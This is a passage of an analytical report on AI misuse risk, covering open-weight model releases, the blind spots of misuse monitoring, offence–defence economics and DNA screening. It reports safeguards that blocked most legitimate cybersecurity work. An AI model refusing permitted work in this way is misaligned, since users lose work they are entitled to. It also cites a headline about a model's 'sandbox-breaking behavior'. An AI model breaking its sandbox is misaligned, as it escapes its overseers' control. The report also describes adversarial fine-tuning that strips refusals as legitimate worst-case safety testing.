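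The hacking training achieved little, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. On simulated networks, the model failed every time unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges.

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, the two did about equally well. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but not by much. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser on SecureBio's tests. Without browsing or special training, gpt-oss did about as well as another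 open-weight model on most biology tests.

This is good evidence about the peak, because OpenAI simulated an attacker with some of the best training methods and the resulting model still did not clearly outperform o3. The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models.

The test could not measure how many people would gain a capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although models may also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain, or in how often they invent facts. Ease of use mattered here because the larger gpt-oss model could run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 had more than five times as many parameters and needed several such chips. The smaller gpt-oss model could run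 on a good laptop, so more people could use it. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger one because it was more capable, which was the right choice for measuring the peak.

The comparison with o3 has a similar limitation, because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's services. A downloadable model that is slightly worse can still give more people access to nearly everything o3 could do. A model that scores below High may also still help novices. o3 was one of the models available in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

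It is also hard to estimate from a test score how many more people could carry out an attack. A model that scores three points higher might enable thousands of would-be attackers if they lack only one piece of advice and the model supplies it, while a 30-point gain might enable none if they are all stuck on laboratory work that no chatbot can help with. To measure this effect for gpt-oss, OpenAI would have needed a trial in which some novices used it and others used the best open-weight models already available.

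The release still seems reasonable, since leading models from the same period did not help novices complete more of the core laboratory tasks in Active Site's trial. But that result supports approving this release, not a policy of approving every release that adds little. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any one of them being a clear step up.

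### The case for watching the peak

The worst possible outcomes depend on the peak, because adding more amateurs cannot cause a kind of disaster that nobody is able to cause. New capabilities also usually appear first at one of a few leading companies. Regulators can find those companies and test their models, but they could not find and test a million users. Today's peak tends to become widely accessible later, so a test of the best model is also a forecast of what many people will be able to do.

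On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in its Astra model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned tests with government agencies. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger protections against misuse.

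If open-weight models took four to seven months to catch up with Astra, as AISI estimated in July, the public could download an equivalent between January and April 2027. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. A rule that took effect only once a million people could use Astra's abilities would leave no such window.

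This is a strong argument for testing the peak, but not for testing only the peak. Early warning helps only if somebody uses the time. A threshold that a leading company crossed in September gives no second warning when the capability reaches everyone else, and the developers who spread it may have no comparable thresholds. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about.

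Peak tests also miss harms that grow while the peak stays the same. Even a monthly test of the worst fake nude anyone could produce would have shown almost no change while the number of victims grew.

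## Why can misuse monitors miss a rise in the number of attackers?

Misuse monitors, such as AI companies' threat teams, fraud-reporting centres and AI incident databases, watch for harmful use of a capability. They can miss a rise in the number of attackers because most look for new or serious cases, and each sees only a small and changing share of other cases. One well-documented case is enough to show that attackers can do something new, but not how many attackers there are.

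### Who watches, and what they see

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and the largest developers have teams that look for harmful accounts, ban them and publish some of the cases. These teams usually can't see what happens next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking users who worked on software for stealing passwords, and says the company could not verify anything they did outside its platform. Google has a wider view than most developers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates computer break-ins for the victims.

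Police and reporting centres rely on victims to tell them about attacks. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) receives a few thousand complaints a day. In England and Wales, people report online crime to the City of London Police's Report Fraud service, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. Victims know what they lost, but they seldom know who attacked them or what tools the attacker used.

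National security agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concentrate on threats to governments and essential services. They may have secret intelligence about who is responsible, but they have little reason to count the attackers who steal from small shops.

AI incident databases collect cases mostly from news reports. One entry might cover a single fake image of one schoolgirl or all the millions of images that Grok made. News outlets also report the first fraud that uses a cloned voice but usually not the thousandth, so the number of entries may level off as the crime becomes common.

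### Models that nobody monitors

No company can watch what people do with an AI model they have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the European Union's Code of Practice acknowledges this and encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) predicted a similar problem for governments. Regulators can find a company that trains large models because it needs a huge data centre, but they have no comparable way to find someone who adapts a small model at home.

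The number of attackers a threat team bans could even fall while the total number of attackers rises. Suppose 1,000 attackers all use one company's online service, and the company bans 30% of them, or 300. A year later there are 3,000 attackers, but 80% of them use downloaded models and only the other 600 use the service. If the company still bans 30% of those, it bans 180 attackers, 40% fewer than the year before.

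Some attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT to write phishing messages and malware, and researched what it could automate with DeepSeek, an open-weight model. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went ahead with the automation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT to criticise American AI and technology policy. OpenAI does not know why the operators chose American AI. It had reported in February that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves. Operators who followed that strategy would not appear in OpenAI's records.

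### A question about the peak

Threat reports often assess whether AI has given attackers a new ability. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". That may well have been true, but it would also have been true if ten times as many people had been using the old playbooks. California's rule that counts only harm from a single incident can similarly miss an increase in the number of incidents.

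OpenAI's judgements on individual cases come slightly closer to measuring access. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the Russian-speaking users anything they could not have got from public sources. Comparing a model's help with public sources is a fair test for skilled programmers, and many of these users' requests required deep knowledge of Windows, but it works poorly for novices, who may have had the same public manuals for years without being able to follow them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a better test, because it can treat a harm as new if that kind of attacker could not have caused it before.

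Anthropic's reports focus more on who the attackers are. In August 2025, Anthropic warned that AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) assesses AI's contribution by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It describes campaigns that a political activist, several criminals and a state spy each kept up against many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises the hacking cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", which is close to a definition of wider access.

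But Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that these are not typical. A dozen such cases could come from 20 attackers or 20,000.

OpenAI's 2026 reports are even less useful for counting attackers. The June report covers two campaigns, and the August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covers one. In June, OpenAI rated the campaigns by how far their posts had spread and found that they had hardly spread. This rating helps to show whether a campaign worked, but if a hundred more campaigns had failed in the same way, each would have received the same low rating.

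The closest thing to a statistic comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score out of 100 based on the attacker's intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

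Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers is growing, but their figures describe the mix of accounts rather than the number of attackers. They selected the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because there was enough detail about what those users did. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

The share of attackers at medium risk or above can also fall while their number rises. Suppose 330 of 1,000 attackers are in this group one year, and 1,000 of 10,000 are in it the next. The share has fallen from 33% to 10%, even though the group has roughly tripled in size.

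### A few attackers among millions of users

A large rise in the number of attackers can go unnoticed even with an excellent detector if nearly all users are innocent. For example, an AI service with 100 million users might have a detector that catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | 1,000 malicious users | 10,000 malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users flagged | 990 | 9,900 |
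| Innocent users flagged | 99,999 | 99,990 |
| Total alerts | 100,989 | 109,890 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1% | 9% |

A tenfold increase in malicious users raises the number of alerts by only about 9%. The company would see almost the same increase if the number of innocent users grew by 9%, or if the false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.109%.

Reducing false alarms would make a rise in attackers much easier to see. If the detector wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 100,000, the same increase in attackers would raise the total from about 2,000 alerts to 10,900. But false alarms are hard to reduce because attackers often ask for the same things as everyone else. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the harmful activity it finds falls into a "gray zone" of requests such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. It therefore looks for patterns in a user's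 behaviour instead of judging each request by itself. A detector that flags fewer innocent users also tends to miss more attackers.

The company could find the rise even with the poorer detector by investigating alerts at random. Out of 1,000 random alerts, about 10 would involve malicious users before the rise and about 90 afterwards. But more than 900 of those investigations would concern innocent people while serious attackers carried on, so threat teams have a good reason to start with the most alarming alerts instead. This protects more victims, but it gives the company a poor idea of how many attackers there are.

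### Known groups and new offenders

Investigators recognise attackers partly by matching them to earlier reports, a method that can't identify someone who has never attacked before. OpenAI connected its Korean-language accounts to a campaign that the security company Trellix had described, and its Chinese-language accounts to groups that two other security companies were tracking. Google's findings from 2026, as Townsend describes them, also mostly concern groups that already have names, including ones linked to China, Iran and North Korea.

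This focus makes sense because a persistent group probably does more harm than a beginner who tries once and gives up. But it also means that monitors tend to notice new attackers late.

Monitors can also miss new attackers who join an existing group or reuse its malware. Anthropic found several criminals who used their own tools and methods, and it suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. If the collective gained a hundred more affiliates, a list of criminal groups would stay the same length. Another group, TeamPCP, has made some of its malware public, and Google expects others to imitate its methods. People who reuse the same malware leave similar technical evidence, so investigators could mistake many new attackers for one busy group.

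Skill used to help investigators tell amateurs from professionals, but Anthropic says it is no longer a reliable sign. It investigated a Chinese-speaking group that had targeted about fifty organisations and was searching for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. An investigator who saw only the attacks might have assumed that an established intelligence unit was responsible. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, which gave it a large advantage over the police and the victims.

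### Crimes that victims don't report

Britain's Office for National Statistics surveys people in England and Wales about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they reported them. From this it estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds against individuals in the year to June 2026. Report Fraud received 348,944 reports directly, or about one for every 13 frauds in the survey estimate. The ratio was about the same for computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, with 62,241 reports and an estimated 817,000 incidents. These comparisons are loose because the reports include crimes against businesses and the survey does not.

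Under-reporting doesn't hide a trend by itself. If victims always reported one fraud in 13, twice as much fraud would produce twice as many reports. The difficulty is that the share changes, sometimes by enough to reverse the trend. An earlier bulletin from the ONS gives these changes for the year to March 2025:

| | Victim survey | Reports to Action Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Up 31% | Down 4% |
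| Computer misuse | Down 32% | Up 36% |

The reports suggested that fraud was falling slightly and hacking was rising fast, but if the survey is right, neither was true. The survey has sampling error, but it doesn't depend on whether victims contact the authorities.

Both sources showed increases in the year to June 2026. Fraud rose by 11% in the survey and 15% in the reports, while computer misuse rose by 23% in the survey and 9% in the reports. The ONS attributes some of the rise in reports to the new reporting system. Computer misuse in the survey was still 54% below its level in the year to March 2017, so these figures don't show record levels of hacking against individuals.

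Wider access could lower the share of crimes that victims report, if newcomers mostly steal small amounts. Among frauds that cost the victim money in the year to March 2025, 70% involved less than £250, and victims got all their money back in 70% of cases. Few people will report a £40 theft that their bank has already refunded, so ten thousand such thefts might add fewer reports than a thousand thefts of people's savings.

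Scaling up the reported figures doesn't solve this. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate for 2025 that is over seven times the losses reported to the FBI. The federation's separate estimates for cryptocurrency crime and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the reported losses, so it seems to have multiplied everything by the same factor. That may give a better idea of the total, but if victims became half as likely to report, an estimate made this way would halve even if real losses stayed the same.

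### No sign of AI at the scene

The recipient of a well-written scam email usually can't tell whether a criminal or an AI model wrote it. IC3's report on 2025 was its first to have a separate section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), 22,364 complaints that year (about 2% of the total) had some connection with AI, and they involved losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

The true figures for AI-assisted fraud are probably higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said AI's share could be understated. Victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, and the FBI could confirm AI's involvement in only $632 million of that.

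Even the trend in these complaints will be hard to interpret. A victim may mention AI after noticing something odd in a celebrity video, but someone who saw a perfect fake may not know that AI was involved. The number of complaints that mention AI could therefore fall as fakes improve. It could also rise simply because people read more about AI scams and begin to suspect them.

AI companies have the opposite problem, because they can see what users ask for but seldom learn whether a crime followed. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in the campaign that Trellix described, but it thought the same people might have been using ChatGPT while they prepared their attacks elsewhere. To connect a conversation with a particular theft, the company generally has to compare its records with those of the police, the victim or a security firm.

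A government can count attackers, such as people who commit fraud, without knowing what part AI played in their attacks. But without knowing that, it can't tell whether AI caused a rise in their number or whether limits on AI models would reverse it.

### Case numbers that measure staff

Suppose a threat team can investigate 500 attackers a year. If it learns of 1,000, it investigates half of them, and if it learns of 10,000, it investigates one in twenty. It reports 500 cases either way, so an outsider who reads only the annual total would conclude that nothing had changed. Meanwhile, the queue would be growing quickly, and attackers who noticed the backlog might offend more, as the crime-wave models predict. The length of the queue would therefore be a better indicator of the number of attackers than the number of finished cases.

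In the roughly 20 months to October 2025, OpenAI reported over 40 harmful networks, or about two a month. That rate could reflect how many networks there were, or how many the company's investigators had time to deal with and write up.

The same is true of the police. The ONS warns that changes in recording practices make police figures "better indicators of police activity than crime trends". Recorded robberies of business property rose by 67% in the year to June 2026, and the ONS says a clarification of the counting rules contributed to the rise. UK Finance, which represents banks, passed on 79% more fraud reports than the year before, mainly because of closer engagement with its members.

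Automated review can also increase the number of recorded cases without any increase in crime. A company that uses AI to review accounts may find twice as many attackers because it looks at more accounts. Neither a rise in recorded cases nor a flat total then reliably shows whether there are new attackers.

### What monitors do catch

Monitors are much better at finding dangerous attacks than at counting attackers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had found using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented this.

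Anthropic disrupted an apparently Russian espionage operation that had targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at nearly every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. Monitors also learn from one another. Because Anthropic published the details of a propaganda operation it exposed in 2025, OpenAI was able to link that operation to people OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

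This work reduces total risk even if the number of attackers remains unknown. If a small share of attackers do most of the harm, stopping them matters more than counting attackers accurately. The companies also use what they learn to strengthen their safeguards, which hinder people investigators haven't noticed.

Individual cases can also give early warning of wider access. When one amateur does something that used to take a team of experts, others can probably do it too. A threat team may notice such a case months before any national statistic changes. But the team would need different evidence to know whether ten or ten thousand people had since done the same thing.

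### Measurements that would reveal wider access

**Victim surveys** avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on police staffing or on victims' willingness to report. Their main weakness is delay. The figures the ONS published in October 2026 cover crimes between July 2024 and May 2026, so they include no crimes from after that summer's open-weight releases.

Businesses need a separate survey. In Britain's latest survey of cyber security breaches, 19% of businesses had suffered at least one cybercrime in the past year, compared with 20% in the previous survey. This is modest evidence against a large surge by then. But each business is counted only once, however many attacks it suffers, so the figure could stay flat while attacks multiplied.

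These surveys count victims, and one attacker with good software can have thousands of them. A more direct way to count attackers is to ask people about their own behaviour, as Thorn did when it asked young Americans whether they had made a fake nude of somebody. The same approach could work for minor hacking or for paying someone to attack a website, if the answers were anonymous, but it would be useless for bioterrorism.

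**Decoy systems** are computers that exist only to attract attacks. Nobody has an ordinary reason to log in to one, so they produce far fewer false alarms than a detector on a service with 100 million innocent users. They also record attacks that no victim would have reported. Vu and colleagues used two networks of decoys to follow attacks after the police closed the booter websites. If researchers keep similar decoys running for years, a change in the recorded number of attacks is less likely to come from a change in how they count.

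Counting the people behind the attacks is harder. Antonakakis and colleagues could sort Mirai's operators into 33 groups because each group used its own control servers. AI agents may make this kind of grouping less reliable, since one person's agents can behave differently on every target, while agents run by many different people can behave alike if they use the same free program.

**The share of first-time offenders** among those arrested can reveal a rise in newcomers even if the police can't make any more arrests. Suppose there are 1,000 experienced offenders and 200 new ones, and the police catch 60 people at random. About 10 of them (17%) will be new. If the number of new offenders grows to 2,000 and the police still catch 60, about 40 (67%) will be new.

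The people arrested aren't a random sample of offenders. Beginners may be easier to catch, and a first arrest may follow years of undetected crime. A change in the share of first-time arrests is still informative if these biases stay roughly constant. Offenders' ages and links to known criminals would also help show whether new people are committing the crime. For example, after videos showing how to steal Kias spread, arrests rose most among men aged 18 to 25.

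Two incomplete lists of offenders can also give an estimate of the total. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They tag some fish, return them, and see what share of the next catch has tags. Suppose an AI company has banned 1,000 attackers, and the police separately identify 500, of whom 50 are on the company's list. The company seems to have found one attacker in ten, so there are probably about 10,000 in total. The estimate can include attackers who use only downloaded models, if the police are as likely to find them as anyone else. If the company and the police focus on the same well-known groups, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

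**The price of criminal services** could change faster than any of these figures. If many more people can steal card details, the price of stolen cards should fall as sellers compete. The fee for moving stolen money through other people's bank accounts should rise, because AI doesn't increase the number of people willing to lend their accounts. Anthropic also describes an established market in stolen access to AI models, where a higher price could mean more criminals want to use the models.

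Prices respond to the amount of crime, though, so they would change in much the same way whether newcomers joined or existing criminals worked faster. They can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a police raid that removes a large seller. Prices would be most useful alongside the share of first-time offenders. If the price of stolen cards fell while that share stayed the same, existing thieves had probably become more productive. Wider access would be the more likely explanation if the share rose as the price fell.

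## When does wider access lower total risk?

Wider access lowers total risk when it helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Consider 1,000 attackers who each try to break into ten companies a year, succeed 6% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success. Together they do $60 million of damage a year. An AI model that finds software flaws then becomes widely available, and the number of attackers doubles. But companies use the same model to find and fix their own flaws, which cuts the success rate to a third of what it was. Damage falls by a third:

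2,000 attackers × 10 attempts × 2% success × $100,000 = $40 million a year

If the success rate had fallen only to 4%, damage would have risen to $80 million. In general, if attempts grow *k*-fold, total harm falls only if the average harm per attempt drops below 1/*k* of its old level. Defenders can offset a doubling by stopping just over half of the attacks that would have succeeded before, but to offset a thousandfold increase they would have to stop more than 99.9% of them.

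Defenders can also reduce the number of attempts. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests in finding flaws and repairing compromised systems, and an attacker who decides how much effort to make in response. Faster repair shortens each compromise and also makes compromises less likely, because the attacker has less reason to invest. In one set of calculations, the defender deters the attacker completely when attacking is expensive enough, but when it costs less than half as much, the defender's best strategy still leaves a 58% chance of compromise. AI could therefore undo existing deterrence by making attacks cheaper.

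Total damage depends on which companies are protected, as well as on the average success rate of attacks. Suppose half the companies in the example become impossible to break into and the other half do nothing. If 2,000 attackers choose targets at random, damage stays at $60 million. If they learn which companies are unprotected and attack only those, damage doubles to $120 million. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on such "trailing-edge" organisations and points out that predictions of a defensive advantage assume companies will invest in defence.

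### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Scholars of war use the term *offence–defence balance* for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined how it changes when both sides invest more. In their example, a country builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good.

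Their model of software works in a similar way. A program contains *F* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defenders find and fix *D* of them. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows about and nobody has fixed is:

*A* × (1 − *D*/*F*)

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect nine of its flaws to be usable, because the defenders have mostly found different ones. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls back to nine if each finds 90, and reaches zero if each finds all 100. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defenders later.

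Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single attacker, but it extends easily to wider access. Suppose each person on either side finds ten of the 100 flaws at random, and every defender shares fixes with all the others.

| People on each side | Flaws known to at least one attacker | Of those, flaws that no defender has fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 41 | 24 |
| 20 | 88 | 11 |
| 50 | 99 | 0.5 |

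Increasing the number of attackers and defenders from one each to five each raises total risk, but increasing it from five each to fifty each makes the risk much lower. This happens because a single defender's fix protects every user who installs it.

The table assumes that nobody adds new flaws. But programmers keep writing new code, so defenders end up better off only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The table also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and suggest that automated tools could have this effect. If both sides use similar AI models, a defender who searches first will probably fix many of the flaws an attacker would have found.

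Nobody knows where today's software lies on this curve, but Firefox offers some evidence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a weaker model. Months later, GLM-5.3 could still build working attacks on Firefox. Firefox's developers had early access to one of the best models, so most other software is probably even further from the point where defenders win.

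Some models don't predict that defence wins in the end. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to make the defender's AI less effective. The second use does nothing against a defender who has no AI, but it becomes more valuable as the defender invests more. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose it by investing more. This suggests that defenders can't assume more spending will keep them ahead. It doesn't mean they would be safer with no AI, because the result concerns the effect of each side's next unit of investment.

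### Why biology may be different

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect all kinds of attack to follow the same pattern. If each of a warship's interceptors has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the ship cannot fill the sky with interceptors the way a country can close the last gap in a wall.

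They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Defenders can catch up in software because they can copy a fix to every machine at almost no cost, but biology seems to lack this feature. Somebody has to manufacture each dose of a vaccine and get it to a patient, and a vaccine for one virus may not work against the next. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may strongly favour attackers. They warn that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

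Some biological defences, such as good masks, work against an airborne virus whether or not anyone has identified it. However, governments can stockpile masks without letting more people learn to make viruses.

The two fields also differ in how many defenders lack expertise. Millions of organisations need to secure their software but lack the skill to do it, so a tool that supplies the skill helps many defenders. Vaccine developers are already experts, so a tool that enables a novice to make a virus makes hardly anyone better at stopping one.

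### Power and open models

Restricting a capability gives power to whoever keeps it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare several ways the world might govern advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. If the US government took control of AI development, they think the risk of misuse would be low, because dangerous capabilities would spread less, but they rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule or some other harmful lock-in as high. If governments intervened little and strong open models spread, they think the risk of misuse would be high and the risk of lock-in medium. These ratings are only their judgement, but they illustrate how a policy can reduce one danger while increasing another.

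In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan worry about a more gradual concentration of power. They argue that a government trying to keep AI capabilities from spreading would need ever stronger controls. It might first license the largest models, then restrict open-weight models, and finally decide what researchers may publish. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. After courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping, so wider access made most people safer even though criminals could also use the technology.

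One reply is that open release spreads power less than it seems to. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the leading developers stay ahead as older capabilities spread. Even when everyone has an equally good AI model, a company with large data centres can run far more copies of it than an individual. Governments can also restrict a capability for a fixed period, which gives them less lasting power than open-ended licensing would.

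Supporters of open-weight models also point to economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, and that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to countries' GDP. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and many new contributors came from Asia, Africa and Latin America. But Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are indirect evidence. Few studies have measured what open-weight models themselves contribute, and even fewer could separate the benefits of the most dangerous models from those of the rest.

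The benefit most relevant to total risk goes to defenders whom no company has approved. Lambert thinks open models help balance attack and defence. A hospital abroad that could not get Mythos could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and search its own systems for flaws. If criminals have already downloaded Kimi, withholding it from the hospital would only make the hospital less safe.

But a criminal can use the model right away, while the hospital may need a budget, trained staff and permission to change its systems. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions, also note that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new tool. An open release could therefore increase risk at first and reduce it in the long run.

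### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Wider access can raise damage for years before lowering it. In the opening example, suppose the number of attackers doubles immediately, but companies take three years to cut the success rate from 6% to 2%. Damage is $120 million a year for those three years, a total of $180 million more than without wider access. After that, damage is $20 million a year lower than at the start, so it would take another nine years to offset the extra damage. If attackers got the tool five months later and companies fixed their flaws on the same schedule, the delay would prevent $25 million of that damage.

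Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the critical period before a capability spreads. She accepts that terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe, but thinks trying to keep a given capability from them indefinitely is a mistake. Regulators can track the few companies that train the largest models, but a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder to control as it gets cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

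Toner would instead use the buffer to prepare. Governments could help power grid and water system operators improve their security, and developers could build new defensive abilities into common software before attackers get them. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these ideas only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

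Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. In the formula, this means taking *N* as given and changing *s* and *h*.

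This policy, which Toner supports, holds back open versions of new capabilities for a while, so legitimate users who want a model they can run themselves have to wait. There is good evidence that buffers exist, because closed models have consistently been ahead of open ones, but less evidence that they last long enough. A lag of four to seven months in hacking is enough time to fix many individual flaws, but probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment. A similar lag in biology would be too short to develop most new vaccines. Toner doubts that the approach would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that society faced several new threats at once.

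### Screening DNA orders

A government that can't control knowledge may still be able to control something an attacker has to buy. Many companies make DNA to order, and a customer who orders the sequence of a virus can use it to build the virus. A company that screens orders checks them against known dangerous sequences and refuses to fill suspicious ones.

Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that governments should make gene synthesis screening mandatory. He says that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch, and that the price of making genes fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. Screening would reduce the number of people who could obtain the material without limiting what anyone could learn from an AI model, so it would work equally well whether a novice used a chatbot or a textbook.

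The main weakness of screening is incomplete coverage. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for the tenth. When Halstead wrote, US guidelines covered federally funded research but not work paid for by companies or private foundations. Those rules grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, so a law would be a more durable basis. AI could also create a new gap. If a design tool produces a harmful agent that resembles no known pathogen, a check against known sequences will miss it. Halstead says screening would have to improve along with the tools.

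Screening probably burdens legitimate users much less than withholding a general AI model would. A few laboratories would have to prove who they are and wait longer for sensitive orders, but most customers would notice little. There is no direct evidence that screening has prevented an attack, and attacks are so rare that such evidence may never exist. The case for screening rests on reasoning about the steps an attacker has to complete, and on past successes in controlling physical goods such as plutonium and pesticides.

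### Giving defenders access first

A company can also give a new capability to defenders before anyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic now sells the same AI model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who can choose the one that suits their work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI has a similar system.

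Restricting access burdens legitimate users. In October, Anthropic said the safeguards on its general models blocked most cybersecurity work, whether or not the user meant harm. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 could look for flaws, but Anthropic redirected requests to write attacks or test a network's defences to weaker models. It did the same with questions about biological research. At that time, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos users also have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default, although some customers are exempt.

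Safeguards have become less disruptive to users. Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupted programmers about 60% less often than Fable 5's. Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as strong.

Glasswing provides the best evidence so far of what a head start achieves. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of the apparently serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software, and 91% were real. Finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the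 company to report flaws more slowly. Businesses that used another Anthropic tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

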